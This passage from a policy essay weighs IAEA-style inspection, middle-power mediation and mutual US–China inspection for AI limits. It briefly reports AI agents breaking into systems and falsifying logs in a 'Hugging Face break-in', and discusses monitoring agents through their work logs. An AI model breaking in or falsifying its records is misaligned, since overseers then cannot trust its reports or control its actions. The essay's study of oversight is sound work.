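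The Finland–Norway call, published by the President of the Republic of Finland, asks all UN members for a new institution, so it supports an international agency. Guterres has endorsed the same design, though reports differ on how strongly. In the post reproduced by Asianet Newsable, he only welcomes the initiative and describes what it asks for, but WAM (2026), the Emirati state news agency, reports that he urged member states to explore the institution. In both accounts he was talking about a UN-wide body, so neither he nor the call can be cited in support of a bloc that inspects in its own name.

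The UN's existing mechanisms fall far short of inspection. Governments, companies and academics met in Geneva in July 2026 for the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which produced a proposal to link existing initiatives and help them adopt compatible standards. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) concludes that this "Dialogue of Dialogues" cannot impose binding constraints on the United States or China. Accascina would begin with a small permanent unit for evaluating models, built from existing UN assets such as its International Computing Centre. Developers would extend their voluntary agreements with London and Washington to this unit. That seems achievable if the companies agree, but a unit that tests the models it is given would not find a hidden data centre.

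In a third arrangement, the United States and China do the checking themselves. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that the two countries lead a coalition, form its initial executive council and each gather their own evidence of compliance. Other states with particular leverage over AI development could join the council later.

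### How IAEA safeguards work

Most supporters of a verification agency have the IAEA in mind as a model. The IAEA's checks are called safeguards, a name that suggests more power than it has.

A state starts by declaring its nuclear material and the places where it keeps it. The agency then does something like a bank audit, which it calls material accountancy:

unaccounted-for material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

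Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg and ships 350 kg. It should have 450 kg left. If inspectors measure 447 kg, either someone took 3 kg or the measurements were slightly off.

The agency judges how much material matters by the "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. A gap of 3 kg is therefore below the threshold, though inspectors would still want an explanation. But if a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it with an error of 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

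The agency's inspectors therefore supplement the accounts with tamper-evident seals and cameras. If the seal on a container is intact, they need not measure the contents again. The cameras record what happens between visits. Inspectors aim to detect the diversion of a significant quantity of separated plutonium within about a month, because a government could quickly turn it into a weapon. For low-enriched uranium, which needs much more processing, they allow about a year.

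Routine inspections check declared sites. If they don't yield enough information, the agency can ask for a special inspection. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) counts this power among the features an AI agency might copy. In the best-known attempt to use it, the agency's samples showed in 1992 that North Korea had not told the truth about how much plutonium it had produced, and in early 1993 the agency asked to inspect two undeclared sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement under which most countries accept these inspections. Inspectors had detected the problem but could not enter the sites without the government's consent.

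Iraq exposed a different weakness. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that it had run a secret weapons programme alongside the declared sites the agency had been visiting. The agency responded with the Additional Protocol in 1997. States that adopt it must declare more of their nuclear industry, including uranium mines and the manufacture of certain equipment, and must admit inspectors to more places at short notice. Inspectors may also collect dust from surfaces, which can contain particles of enriched uranium from undeclared work.

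More than 140 states have brought the IAEA's Additional Protocol into force, but it is optional. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that the states that cause the most concern can therefore decline the most intrusive inspections. Iran applied the protocol for a time without ratifying it, then stopped in February 2021.

Governments can also reject individual inspectors without showing that they have done anything wrong. This lets a state keep out people it suspects of spying, but also people who are good at their job. In September 2023 Iran barred several inspectors who, according to the IAEA, made up about a third of its core group of the most experienced inspectors assigned to the country. The United States and China would ask for the same right over anyone entering their AI laboratories. Limiting how many inspectors each side could reject would reduce the damage.

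### Where chips resemble plutonium, and where they don't

Chips are in some ways easier to safeguard than nuclear material. A plutonium plant handles powders and liquids, which inspectors can measure only approximately, while a chip is a single object with a serial number. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes counterparts to most of the IAEA's methods. Its proposals include tracking components, auditing data centres and having cloud companies check the identity of customers who rent chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that physical inspections take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

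The first problem with applying the IAEA's approach to AI is material accountancy, which works because nobody can copy plutonium, so a gram that leaves one place must turn up in another. An engineer can copy a trained model to a disk and leave the original in place, and an audit of the site would find nothing missing. Counting chips does not detect this, because it does not track copies of the model, which is what matters.

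An AI agency would also have to account for how chips are used over time, as well as for the chips themselves. Eight kilograms of separated plutonium are a concern wherever they are, even if nobody touches them for a decade, whereas a warehouse of switched-off chips has produced nothing but could exceed a training cap within weeks of being plugged in. The agency would have to keep updating its threshold too. The IAEA has used its 8 kg figure for decades because the physics of a bomb does not change, but training methods improve each year.

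Nuclear work leaves traces that an inspector can find long afterwards. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that AI capabilities leave no equivalent traces, and that an "IAEA for AI" that did not solve this problem would copy the institution without the evidence it depends on. This seems right about models but too pessimistic about chips. An agency that only counted hardware and monitored its use would have physical evidence, but it would know much less about what the resulting models could do.

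*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) defends the comparison with the IAEA against several common criticisms. In response to the claim that the IAEA has failed, it argues that most assessments credit the agency with building agreement on safeguards and detecting non-compliance, and that 178 of the 193 UN members belong to it. It also notes that the agency's first safeguards guidelines, in the late 1950s and early 1960s, covered only research reactors and small power reactors. An AI agency could likewise start small, counting chips at declared sites long before anyone agreed to let it examine code.

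Some critics say that the major powers agreed on the nuclear danger in 1957 but do not agree on the danger from AI. The same paper answers that the key states agree to a remarkable degree that advanced AI could threaten national security. But a government that thinks AI is decisive for its security may want limits on everyone, or it may want to develop advanced AI first.

### Whom the IAEA inspects

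Accascina cites the IAEA's founding to argue that the present deadlock need not last. In 1953, he writes, nuclear capability was concentrated in two rival powers and any arrangement looked politically impossible. He says the agency was nevertheless operating four years later because both powers had come to prefer "mutual visibility" to "mutual opacity".

Dwight Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in 1953 to spread civilian nuclear technology under supervision. It later became a way for the superpowers, among others, to check that other countries were not building bombs, but it did not make the American and Soviet weapons programmes visible to each other. Despite their other disagreements, Washington and Moscow both wanted to keep countries such as West Germany from acquiring nuclear weapons, so they backed inspections whose burden fell mainly on others.

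The NPT formalised this difference. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspection of all their nuclear material. In return they received access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise to pursue disarmament from the five recognised weapon states (the United States, the Soviet Union, China, Britain and France). The treaty did not require those five to accept any safeguards, but they have since done so through "voluntary offer" agreements. Each chooses which civilian sites to make available, leaving out whatever it reserves for national security, and the IAEA decides which of those sites to inspect. Lyndon Johnson made the American offer in 1967, partly to answer complaints from countries such as West Germany and Japan that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage.

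The IAEA mostly inspects weaker states with the support of stronger ones, while a middle-power verifier would inspect the two strongest on behalf of the rest. It would also have less to offer them. A country that wanted a nuclear power station had a reason to let IAEA inspectors in, but the United States and China already have the chips and the models, so a verifier could offer each of them only assurance about the other.

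Enforcement would be awkward too. When the IAEA's board finds a state in breach, it reports the matter to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. Washington and Beijing can both veto sanctions, so a finding against either would bring no UN penalty. Its main effect would be to give the other side grounds to stop keeping its own promises. That might be enough, because in an agreement between two roughly equal powers, the prospect of the other side resuming the race is probably a stronger deterrent than anything the Security Council could do.

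An AI verifier so far lacks the superpower support that launched the IAEA. At the UN in September 2026, Donald Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to the background to Aguirre's (2026) statement, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council much the same, according to The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on*. That article favours IAEA-style verification for the most capable systems, based on monitoring computing power, but argues that this cannot succeed without China. It points to UN talks on cyberattacks, where governments agreed on norms only when the main adversaries took part.

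### The Trilateral Initiative

The United States and Russia once prepared to let an outside body, the IAEA, check material from their own nuclear weapons. On 17 September 1996 the American energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, Russia's atomic energy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, and the head of the IAEA, Hans Blix, launched the Trilateral Initiative. According to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, it was meant to fulfil commitments by Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin on verifying such material and to help make their nuclear reductions transparent and irreversible. The three parties set up a joint group to work on the technical, legal and financial problems, and planned to apply the results at a storage site that Russia was building at Mayak in the Urals and at one or more American sites.

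Ordinary IAEA safeguards were unsuitable for the Trilateral Initiative. To confirm that a container holds what its owner declared, an inspector normally measures the contents in detail, but the mass, shape and composition of a weapon component can reveal how the weapon works. *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* (Shea 2001), written while Shea ran the agency's office for the project, explains that this problem disappears once a state has processed the material until it has no secret properties left. The agency would have to wait until then to inspect it. The initiative's harder aim, according to Shea's *The Trilateral Initiative*, was a system for monitoring material irreversibly and for an indefinite period while it was still in classified form.

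AI developers face a similar choice about timing. Outsiders can test a model after its release without learning much that is secret, but by then it may be too late to prevent what the limit was meant to prevent.

*The Trilateral Initiative* (2014), a summary for an IAEA symposium, reports that the three parties held 98 joint events in six years and made substantial advances in both the technology and the arrangements for verification. Shea and Rockwood (a former senior lawyer at the agency) add that the work produced a model agreement that could still serve as a basis for verification.

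Yet the agency never used it to inspect any weapon material. The initiative ended in 2002, after George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin had succeeded the presidents who made the original commitments, and neither government concluded an agreement with the IAEA. Russia finished the Mayak store the following year and never placed it under the agency's monitoring. Some technical problems remained, but politics was the larger reason the parties did not proceed. Signing would have committed each country to indefinite international monitoring, and neither leader needed the arrangement enough to accept that.

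The episode both helps and hurts the case for an outside verifier. It shows that superpowers may consider letting outsiders near their most secret material, and that years of technical cooperation are possible without a treaty. But conditions were unusually good. The Cold War was over, both countries had more plutonium than they wanted, and they were discussing material they had already decided to give up. Washington and Beijing, by contrast, would be asking inspectors to look at technology that both are still competing to improve.

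### Iran's charge of bias

An outside verifier can also lose the confidence of the country it inspects. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's 35-member board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. Iranian officials accused the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, of writing a biased report that gave the attackers a pretext. Iran's parliament then voted to suspend cooperation, and inspectors left the country in early July.

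Grossi replied that his inspectors had found no proof of a systematic Iranian effort to build a nuclear weapon, and that the agency had said so. He said the decision to attack was political and the report could hardly provide a basis for it. He had a fair point, since the unexplained uranium traces behind the finding were real and inspectors had been asking about them for years. But Iran also objected to how others used the report, which no inspector can control.

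Nineteen members voted for the resolution, eleven abstained, and China, Russia and Burkina Faso voted against it. The inspectors' technical findings were separate from the board's political judgement, so a government could reject the judgement without disputing every measurement. A bloc that inspected AI in its own name would find that separation harder to maintain, because the same few governments would employ the inspectors and announce the judgement.

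## The case for a middle-power broker: Swiss and Nordic mediation

A broker never has to announce that one side has violated an agreement, and both sides can ignore its suggestions, so it needs no access to laboratories, data centres or chip records. A few diplomats and technical advisers could do the work and could start now, whereas an inspector has to wait until Washington and Beijing agree on something to inspect.

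Failed mediation would also do less harm than failed verification. A bad inspectorate might wrongly assure one side that the other was complying, while unsuccessful talks usually leave both governments roughly where they began. The main danger is that a government uses talks to delay limits while it continues developing AI.

### From a venue to a proposal

Political scientists Fey and Ramsay cite a count in which third parties mediated 30% of international crises between 1918 and 1996. Third-party involvement ranges from lending a room to writing the agreement. Bercovitch and Lee (2003), in *Mediating International Conflicts*, call the less involved methods non-directive and the more involved ones directive. The table lists the steps from least to most involved. The first two are good offices, and mediation proper begins when the third party proposes terms.

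| Step | What the third party does | A possible use in US–China AI talks |
|---|---|---|
| Venue | Provides rooms, security and privacy | Host engineers and regulators between summits |
| Messages | Carries each side's words to the other | Offer a second route if one government stops answering the alert channel |
| Procedure | Chairs meetings and arranges the agenda | Keep disputes over chip exports out of the safety talks |
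| Drafting | Writes terms that neither side has to claim as its own | Propose a definition of a reportable incident |
| Guarantee | Holds money or documents until both sides have delivered | Collect both sides' declarations and release them together |

Drafting may be the most useful of these at present. After the Shenzhen summit, Trump said that he and Xi both favoured at least minimal safety measures. When a reporter asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to the Czech news site iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements also leave open who would staff the alert channel and what would happen after an alert.

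A Swiss or Norwegian team could draft a rule requiring the US and China to notify each other within 24 hours if an AI agent developed in one country gains unauthorised access to a computer in the other. This rule would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, where both the agents and the main victim were American, or the breach of the Australian health portal. Widening the rule to any incident that could have crossed the Pacific would cover both, but might oblige each government to report every serious security failure at its own laboratories. The drafters would also have to decide whether an American model that a Chinese company runs on a server in Malaysia counts as American.

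A compute threshold raises similar questions, such as whether the total includes later rounds of training. Neither government would want to be the first to propose a narrow definition, because the other would suspect it of hiding something. A third party can propose several definitions without raising that suspicion.

### The SALT talks in Helsinki and Vienna

The closest precedent for hosting is the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), in which the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated their first limits on long-range nuclear weapons. The talks opened in Helsinki in November 1969 and moved between there and Vienna for two and a half years. Finland and Austria provided buildings, security and receptions but did not take part in the negotiations.

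Neutrality helped the superpowers choose the cities, though Finland's was awkward because it had a mutual assistance treaty with Moscow. Neutrality had little to do with the result. By the late 1960s the Soviet Union was catching up in missiles, and neither government wanted to pay for a race to build defences against them. When the delegations got stuck, Henry Kissinger, Richard Nixon's national security adviser, and Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, found a way forward in May 1971 through private conversations in Washington, which they kept from most of the American delegation. Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the main agreements in Moscow a year later.

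But the long technical sessions did produce two agreements of their own in September 1971, eight months before the main ones. One obliged each government to tell the other at once about an accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. The other provided for improvements to the hotline between their capitals. Working groups attached to the SALT delegations had prepared both texts. Accident notification came first because it did not require either side to give up any missiles, and for the same reason it is the most likely first step on AI.

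### Switzerland between Washington and Tehran

A protecting power looks after another country's interests in a place where that country has no embassy. Switzerland took on this role for the United States in Iran in 1980, after Washington broke off relations. Its diplomats have helped American citizens there and carried messages between the two governments.

The channel proved useful in January 2020, after an American drone killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani. Within hours, Washington sent Tehran a message through the Swiss urging it not to escalate. Iran then fired missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, and told Washington through the Swiss that its retaliation was over. The missiles killed no Americans, though more than a hundred suffered brain injuries, and Trump did not strike back. The channel let each government learn that the other also wanted to stop. Discretion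 mattered most, because the Swiss could not pressure either side and an envoy who leaked would have been useless to both.

An earlier Swiss attempt to help the United States and Iran reach a settlement failed. In May 2003 the Swiss ambassador in Tehran, Tim Guldimann, sent Washington an outline of a broad deal that he said had support among Iran's leaders. It covered Iran's nuclear programme, its backing for armed groups and the end of American sanctions. The Bush administration did not take up the offer and complained that Guldimann had exceeded his role. Some American officials could not tell which parts came from the Iranians and which from Guldimann, who wanted the two sides to talk. Others did not want a deal with Iran on any terms, so a more trusted messenger might also have failed.

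The United States and China have embassies in each other's capitals, so they don't need a protecting power. But a Swiss official who told Washington that Beijing would accept a limit would still face Guldimann's difficulty.

### The Oslo channel

In 1992 Israel refused to negotiate openly with the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO), and its official talks with other Palestinian representatives in Washington were making no progress under the attention of the world's press. Terje Rød-Larsen, who ran the Norwegian research institute Fafo, offered a more private channel. In January 1993 two Israeli academics met Ahmed Qurei, a senior PLO official, at a country house near Sarpsborg. If news got out, Israel could say that the academics had been speaking for themselves.

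In May, once its leaders thought the PLO was serious, Israel put a senior official, Uri Savir, in charge of its side, and the two academics stayed on under him. The Norwegians arranged the meetings, kept them secret and mostly stayed out of the room. They became more active towards the end, and in August Johan Jørgen Holst, Norway's foreign minister, spent a night on the telephone settling the last points of wording between the Israeli foreign minister, Shimon Peres, and the PLO leadership in Tunis. Israel and the PLO signed the Declaration of Principles at the White House on 13 September 1993.

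Norway was not strictly neutral. It belonged to NATO, and its governing Labour Party had long been close to its Israeli counterpart, but Norway had also built up contacts with the PLO. Secrecy made the Oslo agreement possible, because it let both leaderships explore concessions that they would have had to denounce in public. Norway's lack of leverage also affected the terms. The historian Hilde Henriksen Waage argues that Norway, a small state with nothing to threaten or offer, had to work within limits set by Israel, the stronger party. The declaration postponed the questions of Jerusalem, refugees, settlements and borders, which the parties never settled. A broker that could only pass on and soften proposals might likewise help the United States and China reach an agreement that favoured whichever was ahead in AI.

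### Algeria and the American hostages

Algeria went further than any of the other mediators. Iranian students had seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979, and a year later Iran still held 52 hostages and refused to negotiate directly with American officials. After Iran's parliament set out its conditions in November 1980, Algerian diplomats began to shuttle between the two sides, explaining to each what the other could accept. In December Iran asked for some $24 billion in financial guarantees. Washington rejected the request, and the Algerians helped the two sides agree on a figure.

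Two arrangements made up for the lack of trust. Iran would not sign a document with the United States, so Algeria issued declarations in its own name that recorded what each had promised, and both governments adhered to them separately. Neither side would act first, so the United States moved about $8 billion of frozen Iranian assets into an account at the Bank of England in the name of Algeria's central bank. The money was to be released once Algeria certified that the hostages had left Iran, which they did on 20 January 1981.

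Algeria's revolutionary history gave it credibility in Tehran that Switzerland did not have, and it already represented Iran's interests in Washington. American officials came to trust its competence. Iran was under pressure from outside the mediation, since Washington held its money, Iraq had invaded in September, and Tehran did not know what terms Reagan would offer. Algeria turned that pressure into steps that both governments could take.

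Its certificate was a small, easy act of verification, because anybody could see whether 52 people had boarded an aeroplane. Very little in an AI agreement would be so visible. The separate declarations are easier to copy than the certificate. The Shenzhen understanding on military decisions, for example, is public only in the two versions that Bessent gave CNBC, which Reuters quoted. A third country could write one version and invite each government to endorse it, so that neither had to sign a treaty with its rival.

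### Does a mediator have to be neutral?

Algeria and Norway both succeeded without being neutral, which fits an argument Saadia Touval and William Zartman made in the 1980s. They wrote that states mediate for their own reasons and that the parties know this. A party accepts a mediator because it expects a better result than it could get alone, even if the mediator is closer to the other side. It may even prefer such a mediator, because its opponent may make concessions to a friend.

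Kydd's *Which Side Are You On?* (2003) gives a different reason why bias can help. In his model, bargaining fails because each side is unsure how far it can push before the other fights. His example is Argentina, which would presumably have left the Falkland Islands alone in 1982 if it had known that Britain would go to war for them. A mediator can prevent such mistakes by warning one side that the other will fight, but only if that side believes the warning.

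To illustrate the problem with invented numbers, suppose Washington wants to exempt its military data centres from a compute cap. It values a deal with the exemption at 100, a deal without it at 60, and no deal at 0. It thinks there is a 30% chance that Beijing would walk out over the exemption. Insisting is worth 0.7 × 100 = 70 on average, more than the 60 from giving way, so Washington insists and the talks fail three times in ten.

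A mediator that knows Beijing's position can warn Washington that Beijing will walk out. One that only wants an agreement would give this warning even if Beijing were ready to accept, since the warning makes a deal more likely. Washington learns nothing from it and insists as before. A mediator that wants Washington to do well has no reason to lie, because a false warning would lower Washington's result by 40 points. Washington can believe this mediator, so it gives way when warned and insists otherwise. Its average result rises to 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 100 = 88, and the talks no longer fail.

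The messenger who can persuade a government to concede is therefore one of its own friends. In June 1999 Finland's president, Martti Ahtisaari, and the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin took NATO's terms for ending the Kosovo war to the Yugoslav leader, Slobodan Milošević, who accepted them. Russia was the closest he had to a great-power ally, and he could see from its envoy's presence that Moscow would not rescue him.

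Kydd's later work concerns a different worry, that the other side will sign and then cheat. A mediator might ease this worry by vouching for the other side. The draft *The Honest Broker* (Kydd 2005) finds that, in a single encounter, such a mediator is credible only if it would rather see no cooperation than see either side exploit the other. A mediator that cares only about cooperation would vouch for anybody. One that favours Washington would not much mind if Washington cheated Beijing, so Beijing has no reason to believe its assurances. According to *When Can Mediators Build Trust?* (Kydd 2006), the mediator must care about the issue, hold a moderate position on it and not find conflict too harmful. A country that mediates repeatedly and wants to keep a reputation for honesty may overcome some of these difficulties.

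The two models are compatible, and talks on AI would raise both problems. While the two powers bargained over the terms of a limit, a friend of each could do more than a neutral country. Britain or Canada could tell Washington what Beijing would not accept, and a government that Beijing trusts could do the same there. A mixed group of middle powers could include friends of both sides, which Switzerland alone could not offer. Once the question was whether the other side would comply, a host that badly wanted its summit to succeed would be the least convincing judge. The group would then need members that feared an American lead in AI as much as a Chinese one, and Singapore may come closer to this than Norway does.

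The statistical evidence is mixed. Burcu Savun found in 2008 that mediators in disputes between states did better when they were biased towards one side and knew more about the parties. Isak Svensson, who studied civil wars, found that biased mediators were more likely to produce agreements with detailed arrangements such as power-sharing, while neutral ones tended to hurry the parties towards any agreement. Research from 2009 on major powers, which drew on American and British interventions in the Balkans, partly contradicts these findings. It found peace more likely with an unbiased third party, because such a party looks for terms that both adversaries can accept. *Mediator Impartiality and Mediator Interest* (Lee 2013) includes both qualities in one model, in which each can add to the parties' trust.

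None of these studies can fully separate a mediator's effect from the kind of dispute it mediated, because warring parties choose their mediators. The studies also deal mostly with wars and military crises. In a nonviolent dispute over how to define a training run, the parties might care more about a mediator's technical competence than its sympathies.

### Geneva as a venue for AI talks

American and Chinese officials held the first meeting of an intergovernmental dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. It ended without a joint statement, and Biden and Xi reached their understanding on nuclear weapons that November at a meeting in Peru. Two years after the Geneva meeting, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to "launch" an intergovernmental AI dialogue, according to a Chinese spokesman quoted in TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. The earlier dialogue had evidently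 lapsed. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggested in the same article that discussing chip exports in separate meetings might improve the atmosphere.

Trade talks are a better precedent for regular meetings. In 2025 Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng negotiated over tariffs in Geneva, London, Stockholm, Madrid and Kuala Lumpur. Britain, Sweden and Spain all belong to NATO. China may strongly object to American allies as inspectors, but it is plainly willing to negotiate in their capitals.

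Bill, who writes the China newsletter Sinocism, wants to make such meetings permanent. His 2026 proposal, drafted with OpenAI's model Astra, is for a "Strategic AI Dialogue" led by Bessent and He. It would meet for two days every quarter in a neutral country, preferably Switzerland, with working groups continuing in between. Its tasks would include shared terminology and measurement, crisis notification and, where appropriate, joint research. Bessent and He would attend at least two meetings a year, because earlier dialogues sank into the bureaucracy and lost the authority to make decisions. Bill is sceptical that the politics will allow it. Switzerland's role would be to host the talks, as Finland and Austria did during SALT.

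Unofficial dialogues, which diplomats call track II, have gone further into the substance. Participants speak for themselves and report back, much as the Israeli academics did in Norway. R. David Edelman, who has taken part in one on AI and national security for seven years, discussed it with Ryan Hass in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), recorded on the sidelines of a UN conference there. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, points to the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together leading scientists from both countries. In Beijing in March 2024, the scientists agreed that no AI system should, among other things, copy or improve itself without human approval or carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own.

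Such a list is a first draft of the definitions that governments lack. But Werbach also explains that officials might not adopt it because both governments want some of the dangerous abilities, such as finding unknown weaknesses in software, for their own militaries and spies. Changing the wording or venue would not remove that conflict of interest.

Switzerland will host the next global AI summit at Geneva's Palexpo centre on 21 and 22 June 2027, the fifth in a series that began in Britain. The theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), a page by the Swiss communications office, BAKOM. The government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, who directed the physics laboratory CERN until 2025, as its delegate. The United Arab Emirates will host the 2028 summit.

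In a joint motion, members of all six political groups in the Swiss parliament argued that hosting the 2027 Geneva AI summit well was not enough and that the government should aim for verifiable results on the gravest risks, according to Swissinfo's *Schweiz soll Risiken bei KI-Gipfel 2027 in Genf ins Zentrum stellen*. The invitations are mainly for ministers responsible for AI, and Albert Rösti, the minister in charge, favours minimal regulation. Gerhard Andrey, one of the motion's sponsors, writes in Inside IT's *Parldigi direkt* that the government has since recommended that parliament accept it.

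Andrey wants Geneva to be the place where countries negotiate rules for the largest AI risks, as Basel is for banking. He also wants a Swiss institute to test AI systems and have its findings recognised internationally. These two roles may conflict. Norway brokered a truce in Sri Lanka that Nordic officials also monitored, and the Tamil Tigers later forced out the monitors from EU countries. Swiss neutrality is also less secure now, because Russia stopped recognising it after Switzerland adopted EU sanctions in 2022.

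### Whether Trump and Xi need a go-between

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, and their governments announced the alert channel and the understanding on military decisions without any third country's help. Bessent and He know each other well. Iran and the United States needed Algeria because Tehran would not talk to American officials, and Israel needed Norway because it would not talk openly to the PLO. Washington and Beijing already talk to each other openly. A middle power that offered to carry messages between two leaders who telephone each other could reasonably expect to be turned down.

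This seems right about messages, and it probably rules out a large political role for any mediator while relations stay as they are. It is less convincing about technical work. Three summits have produced no agreed definition of an incident, a major military operation or a minimal safeguard, and presidents are unlikely to write one at a summit. During SALT, Kissinger and Dobrynin could break a deadlock in Washington but still needed delegations in Helsinki and Vienna to settle the details. American and Chinese engineers could do the same work in each other's capitals, so meeting in Geneva or Stockholm would mainly spare them visas, surveillance and the appearance of having gone to the other side's ground.

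Direct contact can also fail when it matters. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A Swiss envoy could not have forced him to answer, but a foreign ministry can accept a note through a third country without appearing to reward the government that sent it, as Iran did in 2020. The alert channel depends on officials answering during a similar crisis, perhaps after one country's AI agent has damaged the other's hospitals, when each government might blame the other before knowing what had happened. Arranging a second route in advance would take very little effort, but both governments would have to name the intermediary and test the line while they were still on speaking terms.

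## The case for the two powers checking each other

Trump and Xi seem to deal with each other without a go-between, and they may not need an outside inspector either. A government that catches its rival breaking an AI limit may have to impose sanctions or resume an expensive race, so it will want to hear the evidence from its own staff. If a Canadian team told the White House that a Chinese data centre was within the limit, American officials would question how thorough the inspection had been and then check with the CIA. Officials in Beijing would do much the same, so an outside verifier would add a step without replacing any.

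The United States and China also have the engineers to inspect each other's AI. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, puts the pay of inspectors at the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) at $80,000 to $130,000 a year. A senior engineer working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Washington and Beijing could borrow engineers from their own companies for a few months at a time, which Norway could not do on the same scale.

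Governments are also reluctant to share what they find. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, but did not publicly name the missile for more than three years, partly to protect its sources. A middle-power verifier would depend on tips from governments, which would probably remove the most useful details before sharing them.

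Perhaps the best argument for mutual inspection is that each side can retaliate if the other blocks inspections. If Beijing barred American inspectors, Washington could bar Chinese inspectors from American laboratories the same day. The IAEA could not respond in kind when Iran barred the agency's most experienced inspectors in 2023.

### Inspectors inside each other's laboratories

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) takes this reasoning furthest. Its proposal, "Whole-Lab Inspection", would place American inspectors inside Chinese AI companies and Chinese inspectors inside American ones. They could walk around the offices and data centres, question employees, and read, but not alter, internal messages, work logs, code and records of what the chips are doing. They would in effect see what a company's head of security sees, but could not run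 anything.

The commentary, which credits the idea to Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, says that companies already collect most of what an inspector would need. It says they save logs of every experiment and that most record employees' screens and keystrokes, but it cites no evidence for the claim about recording. Inspectors could start with the jobs that use the most computing power and check whether any are research into making AI more capable. They could limit how long AI agents work unsupervised, watch how much computing power a company uses to run its own models internally, and stop AI systems from launching training runs by themselves.

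Reading AI agents' work logs would cover limits that counting chips does not, since a reader might notice an agent inventing a training method. It needs no new hardware, so the two governments could start as soon as they agreed. The delay that technical researchers expect while they develop secure chips and sensors would then matter much less.

The writers also answer the obvious objections. They argue that AI companies keep secrets so badly that a foreign inspector would add little to what a rival already learns, since staff change jobs and states can bribe or hack their way in. To find hidden projects, they rely on the usual checks of chip sales, satellite images and electricity use. If one country withdrew its consent, the other could fall back on export controls or on sabotaging training runs.

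The argument about secrets is the weakest of these. Stealing research takes time and yields fragments, while an inspector with access could read a laboratory's whole archive. "Read-only" access stops inspectors from changing files but not from remembering them. An OpenAI engineer who spent six months on loan to DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, would come home with ideas, and so would a DeepSeek engineer on loan to OpenAI. The proposal might still be worthwhile to a government that feared losing control of AI more than losing its lead, but neither Washington nor Beijing talks that way yet.

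Inspectors also could not read all the logs, so AI Frontiers suggests that they use AI agents to search for violations, either the company's own or trusted outside ones. A company's own agents would be helping to investigate their maker, and the agents in the Hugging Face break-in falsified logs. Inspectors would need a way to confirm that the records were genuine, which brings back part of the technical problem the proposal is meant to avoid.

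### A council of two

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has written a proposal closer to treaty language. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the cap in the earlier worked example. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and either side could refuse. The inspectors could not take any data or storage devices from the site.

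These thresholds are low. The draft lets anyone run up to 16 H100 chips without monitoring. At the 40% efficiency used earlier, 16 chips deliver about 6.4 × 10^15 FLOP a second, so they would reach the lower threshold in about 18 days and the upper one in about five years. A moderately large university project, even one in a third country, could therefore need the signatures of both the American and Chinese governments.

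The United States and China would at first be the only members of the executive council. Decisions would need consensus, and each member could veto the work of a technical body that handled declarations and tracked chips. That body would have to pass everything it learned, unfiltered, to both governments to support their own verification. Auditors supplied by the two countries would also work inside selected organisations, such as former AI laboratories that had moved into neighbouring fields.

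MIRI defends the arrangement on the grounds that the two governments would insist on reaching their own conclusions whatever a treaty said, and that a small council can act quickly. But the council would have to approve by consensus every challenge inspection, which is a visit to a suspected undeclared site, so China could block a US request to inspect a Chinese bunker. The inspected country would also have to approve the inspectors.

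The draft says it takes this mechanism from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the convention does the opposite. Its inspections go ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop them, and neither the accuser nor the accused votes. That rule needs a council that includes other countries. MIRI could repair its clause by letting either power order a visit without a vote, up to a yearly quota, as the United States and the Soviet Union could for missile inspections. The draft already limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in any one country.

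Even this plan could give outsiders a role. The technical body would test declared models at its own sites or at monitored ones, and could share a summary of the results with other governments without sharing the model. The two powers would appoint its director-general together, and might well choose someone from Singapore or Switzerland.

### Who has inspected whom

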